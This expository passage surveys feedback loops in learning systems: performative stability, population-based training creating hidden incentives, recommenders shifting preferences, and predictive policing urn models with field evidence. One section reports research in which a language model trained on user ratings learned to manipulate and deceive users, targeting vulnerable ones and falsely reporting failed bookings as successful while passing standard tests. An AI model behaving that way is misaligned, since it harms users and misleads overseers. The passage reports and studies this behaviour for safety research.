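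A policy that chooses evenly at every stage survives 34.9% of the time. Suppose the learner alternates between policies slightly to either side of this one, so that worlds A and B arise equally often. A small shift towards action 1 then raises survival in A by as much as it lowers it in B. Mandal calls such a mixture locally stable. But in the same worlds, a policy that always chose action 1 would survive every run in A and 10.7% of runs in B, or 55.4% on average, so the mixture is not globally stable. Mandal proves that no mixture is. For this chain, the bound implies that, whatever the mixture, some fixed policy would have survived at least 6.25 percentage points more often.

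A learner should not act on that comparison. If it deployed "always action 1", the environment would become world B and the learner would survive only 10.7% of the time. The even policy is performatively optimal here, since no policy has a survival rate above 34.9% in the worse of its two worlds.

Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reaches local stability for any response, however abrupt, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds. For global stability, the transition probabilities must stay within ε_P of a fixed reference. A similar rule then approaches global stability up to a shortfall of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the shortfall is 9, and no policy can earn more than 10.

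The paper describes a shortfall proportional to ε_P as unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners with limited data. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.01, it covers learners with up to about 8,300 runs. In the survival chain, a shortfall remains even with unlimited data, but it is proportional to ε_P² and therefore much smaller.

### Linear control

Control theorists often describe a system by

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

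where x is the state, u the controller's action and w a random disturbance. The drug with persistence of 0.8 has this form. Its state is the cure rate, its action is the forecast, A is 0.8 and B is 0.04. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out that many populations with memory reduce to such a system near equilibrium. They then let the controller's policy affect A. Their example is a famous investor whose strategy changes how the public trades, and therefore how prices move.

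In their model, A varies randomly around a fixed average, and the policy affects only the distribution of that variation. This can still determine whether the expected squared state grows or shrinks. If A is always 0.9, the squared state is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. If A still averages 0.9 but has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared state is multiplied by 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, so it grows even though the average dynamics are stable. The model doesn't cover the drug company that loses its patients' trust, because the loss of trust changes B, which Cai and colleagues hold fixed.

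They look for a stable policy, which minimises expected cost under the dynamics it induces. Their condition for a unique stable policy limits a weighted sum of the dynamics' sensitivity to the policy at each step. Early steps can matter more because their effects pass through all later steps. If a disturbance halves at each step, about 0.1% of it remains after ten steps, but if it grows by 20% per step, it becomes about six times as large. For strongly stable dynamics, a small total sensitivity is enough. For unstable dynamics, the condition also requires sensitivity to be much lower at early steps than at late ones.

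Cai and colleagues find the stable policy by repeated gradient steps, and prove that the expected squared distance to it falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of steps. They test the method on a stock investment problem in which an investor tries to minimise risk and the investment policy affects how prices move, and report that the results support their analysis. An investor who adopts the stable policy minimises risk given how the public reacts to it, but does not consider trading differently to make that reaction less volatile.

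## Which training procedures find the incentive to steer

The learners in the previous section plan ahead because their designers gave them objectives that cover many steps. A forecaster with a one-step objective can also end up steering if another part of its training favours models that reduce later losses.

Suppose a drug company tests two forecasting programs in two countries, using the drug from the first section, whose cure rate is 0.6 + 0.2q. The company scores every forecast before patients respond to it. Program A announces an accurate 75% every round. Program B has a fault that makes it announce 83.3%, which raises the cure rate in its country to 76.7%. At the end of the year, the company keeps the program with the lower loss on its latest 10,000 patients. Program B's expected loss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for program A, so the company keeps program B almost nine times in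 ten. Neither program plans ahead, and the best one-round forecast in program B's country would be 76.7%. The company still ends up with a forecaster that steers, because it compares the programs after patients have adjusted to them.

### Present, detectable and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that can change the data they will later receive. They distinguish three properties of an incentive to do so:

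- The incentive is present if changing the data would improve the learner's performance.
- It is detectable (their word is "revealed") if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a detectable incentive because it has too little data, for example.

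According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a recommender has an incentive to control its users' opinions only if the content it selects influences those opinions and the changed opinions influence its objective. A designer can unintentionally make the objective depend on changed opinions by counting clicks over a longer period.

It is harder to tell whether a system is pursuing such an incentive, because any recommendation can change users by accident. *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a recommender's influence as goal-directed if the recommender adapts its behaviour to changes in how users react. Program B fails this test because its fault would make it announce 83.3% even if patients ignored forecasts. The company's yearly comparison passes because it would usually pick program A if patients ignored forecasts. In this example, the steering comes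 from the selection process and not from either program.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which steering is very easy to learn, so if a learner never steers, its training procedure probably did not find the incentive. They want each learner to minimize only its current loss, and they count steering as a failure.

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best one-step prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first number drops to zero on the next step. The learner can therefore accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to reduce its error on the next step. If the first number's variance is normally 1, doing so lowers the total loss whenever γ is above 0.25.

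In the other test, an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives the following rewards.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent with γ above 0.5 should always cooperate. The researchers set γ to 0, so defecting is the best choice. The agent observes nothing and learns a single number that determines its probability of defecting.

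Learners almost never steered under ordinary training, which was gradient descent in the supervised test and a basic policy gradient method in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Selecting among learners

Adding population-based training (PBT), a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate, changed the results. PBT trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly varies the settings of all of them. The copies include what the successful learners have learned as well as their settings. In these tests, PBT ranked learners by their performance on the last step of the interval.

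With PBT and a large population, learners often failed both tests, although each one still minimised only its current loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each agent's own learning pushes it towards defection, but PBT keeps copying the cooperators. This is because, if the interval is two steps or longer, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 on the last step, while one that always defects earns −0.5.

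Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and a short interval gives PBT more opportunities to copy it. The interval is a poor measure of how far ahead the procedure effectively plans, because a longer interval includes more delayed effects but also leaves more time for ordinary learning to undo the selection.

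PBT produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, which is too short to include any later effect of an action. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT was exploiting a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it now receives the reward for that earlier cooperation. If an agent cooperates with a constant probability p, its average reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p.

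They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. If the example continues, both defectors earn −0.5 in the third round while the cooperators earn 0, so PBT starts to replace the defectors. All five agents are cooperating again by the sixth round. A lone cooperator among defectors would earn −1 and be replaced at once, so in this simple case one-step selection can preserve cooperation but not start it.

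As a check, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over each interval. This process produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if it had no correlation to exploit.

Correlation between successive moves can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning with γ = 0 estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If both previous moves were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat its previous move mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating, and repeated cooperation earns more than repeated defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time and both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect.

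These failures occurred only when the researchers started each run with cooperation as the previous move and an artificial memory of an unrewarding defection. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning often fails in this way.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to hide the incentive again. They train several learners in separate copies of the environment and rotate each learner to a different copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that cooperates lowers its own reward, and the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy.

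The drug company could do the same by swapping its two programs between the countries every round. Program A would then always face patients accustomed to a forecast of 83.3%, and its expected loss would fall to 0.1792. Program B would face patients accustomed to 75%, and its loss would rise to 0.1944. The yearly comparison would now favour the accurate program.

In both tests, context swapping reduced steering almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was in small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time (with ten learners and an interval of one). In every run, context swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

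### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the reader will click and puts an article at the top of the page. That reader's type then becomes more interested in the kind of article at the top, and its loyalty to the site changes in proportion to its interest in that article. Both changes carry over to later steps, and more loyal types visit more often.

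The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. The researchers trained 20 at a time, with and without PBT, and repeated the experiment 20 times. PBT copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. Accuracy improved faster with PBT, but the readers' interests and the mix of reader types also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type, much like the end states in Saig and Rosenfeld's model.

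A recommender that learns faster might change its readers faster even if training doesn't select for steering, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy. They measured how far each reader type's interests and the mix of types had moved from their starting points. Recommenders trained with PBT caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy, but less below it.

The simulation's code makes readers more interested in whatever the site recommends. The researchers accept that this shift happens "by construction", but they claim that PBT can increase its speed or extent. The comparison supports this claim because both groups of recommenders faced the same rules. The comparison does not show how strongly real readers respond to recommendations. Even within the simulation, the result requires that all reader types start out about equally common and that loyalty changes faster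 than interests.

Context swapping did not work here. With PBT it had no clear effect on the shift, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The researchers attribute this to the copies of the site developing different audiences, so that the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Context swapping would often have this problem with real populations too, since two cities or two groups of patients are rarely interchangeable.

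*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reuses this simulation to test an objective that removes the incentive to manipulate readers' preferences. It finds that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety when the environment itself is unstable. Readers' interests can still drift even when no learner benefits.

### Lengthening the horizon of a recommender

PBT lengthened the horizon by accident, but designers of recommenders also lengthen it deliberately. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared one-step and long-horizon recommenders, both trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, on simulated users over ten steps.

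Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle. Users choose less randomly when their preferences point in certain directions, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those directions. Users' preferences and their expectations about future content carry over from step to step. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the site to satisfy, so the recommender can shift their preferences through the content it offers.

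The researchers measured influence by valuing the same chosen items under three sets of preferences: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations.

| Preferences used to value the items | One-step recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
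| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved 31% more engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would not have valued at the start. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far. The effect is again partly built into the setup, and the researchers acknowledge choosing a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The experiment adds a direct comparison between horizons.

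A longer horizon does not always mean more influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that a system influences a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system took no action. The system has an incentive to influence the person if every optimal policy does so. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon matters.

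1. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a learner trained over a shorter horizon never gets to try them. The transit agency's five-week campaign is an example.
2. Influence may have an initial cost that only a long horizon can recover. In their example, a user named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one earns −100. It also turns him into an enthusiast, and each later one earns 100. If inaction earns nothing, the strategy loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. With an infinite horizon, it is worthwhile if γ is above 0.5.
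3. Influence may have a delayed cost that a short horizon leaves out. Clickbait raises engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a one-step recommender chooses it and a longer-horizon one may not. The paper notes that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The second effect leads to a theorem about simple deterministic problems in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If influence raises the long-run average reward above the best the system could achieve without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. The clickbait example shows that even a one-step horizon isn't always safe.

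### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports harmful influence at horizons of only one or two conversational turns. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

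Each conversation had a new user, so no user's state carried over between conversations. But in two-turn conversations, the first reply could affect the second rating. In one setting, a user asked whether to try something harmful, such as gambling, and the simulation then determined whether the user tried it. Users who tried it had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. Because the training rewarded whole conversations, it also rewarded replies that persuaded users to try the harmful activity.

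The measure of this influence was the share of users who took the harmful action, which rose greatly during training. Another language model judged other kinds of harmful behaviour. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted that encouragement. In a booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. When only 2% of the therapy users did, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them. In another version, half of the users were vulnerable and could be told apart from the rest only by their favourite colour, which the model learned to use to identify them. When both groups opened the conversation identically, the model had to find out which kind of user it was talking to. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users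 and 20% of conversations with other users.

Standard tests would have missed the targeted behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They suspect that their multi-step training method was too weak and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but the experiment does not test this. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, there may have been an incentive that the learner could not pursue.

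The simulated users are open to the same objection as the simulated readers. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including booking tools that always fail and harmful actions that users enjoy. They reply that their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does, and that it can emerge even when only a small minority of users are vulnerable. The 2% result makes this reply fairly convincing for therapy-like conversations. But the researchers decided how those users would rate bad advice, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real users would reward it.

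This also differs from steering a population over many forecasts, because the model's replies raised ratings within the same conversation, as when a drug company scores a single forecast after patients respond. *MONA* (2025) proposes training on one step at a time to limit the planning that optimisation produces, but this cannot remove an incentive whose benefit arrives within that step.

### Evidence from real platforms

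Many commercial recommenders still show whichever item has the highest predicted chance of brief engagement, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). The paper also describes a model at Spotify that predicts how strong a user's future listening habit for an item will be. The recommender uses these predictions to encourage habits that develop over months. In repeated randomised comparisons, this increased engagement with the app.

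*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) extends the horizon by training on short-term proxies for later engagement and retention, because data on whether users stay with a service are scarce and arrive late. The proxies come from users' next few interactions and include negative reactions and "rabbit holes" of related content. Engagement and retention both improved in a long-running online experiment. Even if a model trained this way predicts only near-term signals, its training rewards delayed effects when those signals predict retention. Its horizon then depends on the choice of signal as well as on any discount factor.

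Higher retention could mean that a recommender serves users' existing preferences better, or that it has changed those preferences. An experiment that measures only engagement and retention cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender learned from this and changed which categories of content it showed them. This inadvertently made the platform more engaging, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended, which the researchers describe as a backfire.

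The researchers compared exposure, engagement during and after the campaign, the mix of content in users' feeds, and the rate at which users responded to it. Together, these measures point to adaptation by the recommender rather than persuasion or novelty alone. The temporary change lasted because the recommender trained on records of it, which can happen without planning or any incentive to steer.

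## Runaway feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing can entrench the patterns in past police records. It uses recorded incidents to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. The patrols discover some crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and these become data for the next forecast.

The best-known system is PredPol, later called Geolitica. Its algorithm comes from seismology and treats crimes like earthquakes that cause aftershocks. For each small area, it forecasts a rate of incidents

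rate(t) = b + Σ kω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where b is a background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents in that area, k is the number of further incidents that each one sets off on average, and ω determines how quickly this effect fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the analogy: seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, but police find more crime in the places they patrol.

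### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability equal to its share of recorded incidents. If 60 of the 100 recorded incidents are from A, the officer goes to A with probability 60%. The officer then discovers an incident with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B, and adds it to the record. These probabilities equal the true crime rates, so the officer is equally observant in both areas.

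Mathematicians can model the record of crime as a Pólya urn, with red balls for one area and black balls for the other. Drawing a ball can add another of the same colour.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. A's share of the record eventually settles at a random level, which follows a beta distribution with the two initial counts as its parameters. The crime rate affects only how fast the record grows. If the record starts with one incident from each area, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 incidents from A and 40 from B, A's final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If biased policing produced that 60–40 split, later patrols will preserve it on average.

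*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation by Chapman and colleagues that produced a similar result. Chapman's team scattered crimes at random over a map and sent police to the ten areas that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, but not when the team removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues point out that the shortage of patrols may have contributed as much as the algorithm, because only ten areas could receive police even if the forecasts were almost equal across areas.

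If the crime rates differ, one area eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give an example with a 10% rate in A and an 11% rate in B. Their goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would give A 47.6% of them. In the urn model, however, B's count always grows by a larger percentage than A's, so B's share of the record keeps rising and A's share of patrols falls to zero.

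Lock-in can take an extremely long time. If each area starts with 100 incidents, then, leaving chance aside, B's count must grow ninefold for its share to reach 55%, and by a factor of about 30 billion for its share to reach 90%. With rates of 10% and 20%, B would reach 90% after an 81-fold increase. When two areas have similar crime rates, the initial record therefore matters much more in practice than the eventual lock-in.

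PredPol gives less weight to old incidents, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated urns in which each entry has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. All the patrols still ended up in one area. The deletions remove about the same percentage of both areas' counts, so they do not bring the shares closer to the true crime rates. They can even concentrate patrols in one area sooner, because each new incident makes up a larger part of a smaller record. With crime rates of about 10%, the record holds only about ten incidents at a time. An area can then lose its last entry by chance, and the officer never goes back there, even if that area has more crime.

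### Adding reports from residents

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Let discovered incidents have weight w_d in the record and reported incidents weight w_r, with the two weights adding up to 1. Assume that residents report crimes at the true rates. If A's current share is x, the expected daily additions to the record are

A: w_d λ_A x + w_r λ_A

B: w_d λ_B (1 − x) + w_r λ_B.

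The share stops changing when A's share of these additions is also x. If B has more crime, this condition becomes

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r λ_A = 0,

where Δ = w_d(λ_B − λ_A) and R = w_r(λ_A + λ_B). The solution between 0 and 1 is

x = ν − √(ν² − w_r λ_A/Δ), with ν = ½ + R/(2Δ).

For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives the following long-run shares.

| Weight of discovered incidents | Share of patrols sent to A |
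|---|---|
| 0% (reports only) | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 29.0% |
| 100% (no reports) | 0% |

The initial record no longer affects the result, because reports keep arriving from both areas. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it. But with equal weights, the remaining error in this example is 1.2 percentage points, which is probably smaller than the other errors in most police records. The error grows when the areas differ more. For example, with rates of 5% and 15%, A should get 25% of patrols but gets 17.7%.

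The assumption about reporting matters more. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which used only crimes that victims reported. Districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. This bias arises even when patrols add no data to the record.

### Correcting the inputs

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discovered incidents. If 90% of patrols go to A, the force keeps each incident discovered there with probability 10%, and each incident discovered in B with probability 90%. In general, the expected additions from discoveries become

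A: x λ_A (1 − x) and B: (1 − x) λ_B x.

The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both, so the record grows in proportion to the true crime rates. The method is a version of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey statistics, which gives less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. Reports from residents need no filter, because patrols do not affect them in this model.

The correction discards 82% of discovered incidents when patrols are split 90–10 between two areas with equal crime rates. It also cannot help a force that already sends every patrol to one area, because that force discovers no incidents in the other.

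Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with data from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 entries, and estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day, so the first district should get 56.7% of patrols. Without the filter, it ended up with all the patrols when the urn used only discovered incidents. When reported incidents had equal weight, the error was smaller, and the formula above puts the district's share at 59.9%. The filtered urns converged to about the correct share in both cases.

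The researchers then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm. Each day they trained it on the previous 180 days of incidents and sent police to one of two districts, with probability proportional to its forecasts. In 300 one-year simulations, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not converge to the true rates. With filtered inputs, the forecasts were still very noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. A police force can apply this filter without access to the algorithm's code, but it has to know how likely it was to patrol each area and which incidents its patrols discovered.

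### Oakland

Ensign and colleagues built on a study of the same city, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared the locations of drug arrests in Oakland with estimates of where drug users lived. Lum and Isaac made the estimates by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

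Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the arrest records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The simulated patrols did not change the data, so this result involves no feedback and shows only that the algorithm reproduces the pattern in the records.

To study feedback, a second run of the simulation increased the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and added the extra crimes to the algorithm's data. The gap between forecast crime rates in targeted areas and those elsewhere then grew more than it had in the original run. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows how the loop would work but does not measure its strength in Oakland.

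The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that few independent reviews exist because the companies have not released their raw data. Drug users may also commit drug offences away from home. HRDAG responds to such criticism in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, saying that about 65% of the recorded incidents related to possession, for which a user's home is a reasonable proxy for the location of the offence. HRDAG also says the feedback result does not depend on the study's estimates of drug use, because extra discoveries in targeted areas would make even a representative record unrepresentative. This is correct for the feedback loop, but the claim that the targeting was disproportionate still depends on the estimates.

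### Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a field experiment instead of a simulation. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm that PredPol used. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. Officers did not know which kind of map they had.

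The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

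The experiment compares the algorithm with human analysts, so it would not reveal a bias that both share. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, or whether stops and searches increased without leading to arrests.

The experiment also cannot rule out a runaway loop. The two methods alternated from day to day in the same divisions, so any effect of one day's patrols on the record would carry over to later days under both methods. Detecting a slow divergence would require separate areas that each used one method throughout. Semsar and colleagues likewise object that the study did not examine how police concentrate after long use.

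A strong loop was unlikely in any case, because the algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles using crimes mostly reported by the public, and did not use arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted for arrests or crimes that depend on police discretion. The doubling of arrests inside the boxes supports their caution, because a system trained on arrests would have added those arrests to its data on the places it had chosen.

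### Baltimore

Few studies compare predictive policing with what it replaces. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with PredPol's algorithm and two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, one using a month of past crime and the other using all the available history. They tried eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

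PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police allocation in five. The hot-spot methods were also subject to feedback. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period, although on one measure the racial gap grew fastest under one-month mapping in five settings. Despite its short memory, one-month mapping also distributed police most unevenly among neighbourhoods in every setting.

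In some settings, the algorithms sent more police to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. This fits the urn model, in which feedback amplifies whatever differences the record contains. But the simulation treats crimes in the police database as the true crimes, so it cannot show whether Baltimore's records were already biased. It also assumes that patrols do not deter crime.

### Current use and the law

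Police in Europe still use place-based forecasting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that several EU member states have adopted predictive policing. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a deployed British example, a West Midlands Police model that predicts knife crime. The paper warns that arrests are a poor proxy for offending, especially for offences that police discover through stop and search.

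The EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not apply when a system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

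Forecasts about places fall outside the ban because they don't in principle assess individuals. The guidelines' example is a system that scores areas for burglary or knife crime so that police can decide where to patrol. According to the law firm Freshfields, this exemption ends if police use location data to profile a person. The Commission warns that historical crime data can reinforce bias, but the ban depends on whether a system predicts people's behaviour, so a place-based system remains outside it even if it has a runaway feedback loop.

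Forecasts about people can create a loop too. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of people they expected to be involved in violence. Saunders and colleagues (2016) found that people on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because some officers used it to find suspects. If such arrests then count as evidence of risk, the forecast has helped to create the evidence that supports it. A regulator applying the AI Act's exception would need to know whether an arrest is independent evidence or the result of an earlier prediction.

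### Why the loop needs no foresight

In the drug and traffic examples, forecasts change people's behaviour, but in the urn model the true crime rates stay fixed and only the record changes. The record is still a state because it carries over from day to day and determines where the next patrol goes. A lender that retrains its model only on applicants it accepted has a similar problem. In both cases, an analyst who sees only the record may mistake a change in what the institution observes for a change in the population.

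The officer's rule has no horizon at all. It matches patrols to the current record and ignores their effect on later records. To see why this is enough, suppose that the crime rates are equal, the record contains N incidents, and the officer discovers another. A's expected share becomes

[N/(N + 1)] × old share + [1/(N + 1)] × share of patrols.

In the notation of the linear forecasting model, persistence β is N/(N + 1) and influence α is 1/(N + 1). They add up to 1, so the natural level, which pulls a population back in that model, has no weight here. The officer sets the share of patrols equal to the old share, so the expected share doesn't change. Every split of the record is therefore a stable pair, however wrong it is.

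The loop persists even when the record fades, as the simulations showed, because nothing independent of the patrols corrects the shares. Reports from residents supply such a correction. An officer who ignored the record and visited each area on half of all days would also supply one, because the record would then converge to the true shares.

### What a long-horizon learner would do

Some researchers already train patrol systems by reinforcement learning. In one system that Semsar and colleagues review, a patrol gets a reward if it is present where a crime happens and a penalty if a crime happens where there is no patrol.

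A simpler learner maximises the number of incidents its officer discovers. If it is given the rates, 10% in A and 11% in B, it sends every patrol to B from the first day, whatever the horizon or discount factor, because today's patrol changes the record but not tomorrow's chance of a discovery. If it has to estimate the rates, a longer horizon makes it more worthwhile to visit both areas first. The difference of one percentage point would equal two standard errors only after about 7,500 visits to each area.

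A forecaster scored on the accuracy of its predictions has a stronger incentive to distort patrols. Suppose areas A and B have the same crime rate, patrols discover every recorded incident, and the system forecasts a probability q that the next recorded incident will be in A. If the police send a share q of patrols to A, the next recorded incident is there with probability q, so every forecast is accurate. The expected squared loss after the police respond is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. Even a forecaster that looks only one step ahead therefore does best with a forecast that sends all patrols to one area.

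If the forecaster is instead scored before patrols respond, its horizon matters. A one-step forecaster repeats the current share and has no reason to change it. A planner that starts at 50% can announce 100%, which raises its loss from 0.25 to 0.50 in the first round and lowers it to zero in every later one. This beats announcing 50% forever if γ is above 0.5. The forecaster then scores perfectly even though half of all crime happens in an area that no officer visits.

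Reports from residents weaken the forecaster's incentive to concentrate patrols in one area. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the forecast's influence on the record is one third, and a one-step forecaster scored after the response gets its best score by staying at 50%. If discovered incidents have more than two thirds of the weight, the influence exceeds one half and the forecaster again sends every patrol to one area.

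Scoring forecasts on the true crime rates removes this incentive if patrols do not affect crime, because changing the record cannot make the true rates easier to predict. A long horizon can then be useful, because a learner whose forecasts direct patrols may accept some error now to send officers to a neglected area and learn its crime rate. A police force could avoid that error by choosing some patrols at random and publishing the best estimate separately.

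If patrols deter crime, the true crime rates also become part of the state. In the Los Angeles experiment, crime fell by 7.4% at the average amount of patrolling on days when patrols followed the algorithm's predictions, and by 3.5% on days when they followed the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues say these estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Deterrence can also counteract the feedback loop, since fewer burglaries in a patrolled area mean fewer reports from it. Residents seldom report drug possession, so patrols probably affect the record of it more through discoveries than through deterrence.

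A forecaster scored on true crime could again gain from steering if deterrence were strong, but obtaining the true rates is the harder problem. Lum and Isaac note that victim surveys give national estimates of unreported crime, while no representative record exists for individual neighbourhoods. A city that wanted to score its forecasts this way would have to run its own survey, with a sample large enough to compare the areas its police patrol.

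## Feedback loops in lending

A credit model predicts whether applicants will repay, and the lender's decisions then affect the data for the next model. This can happen in at least five ways:

- A refusal leaves the outcome unknown, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.
- A high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.
- A default lowers the borrower's later credit score, while a repaid loan raises it.
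- Applicants may change their payment patterns to look less risky.
- People in a group that lenders often refuse may stop applying.

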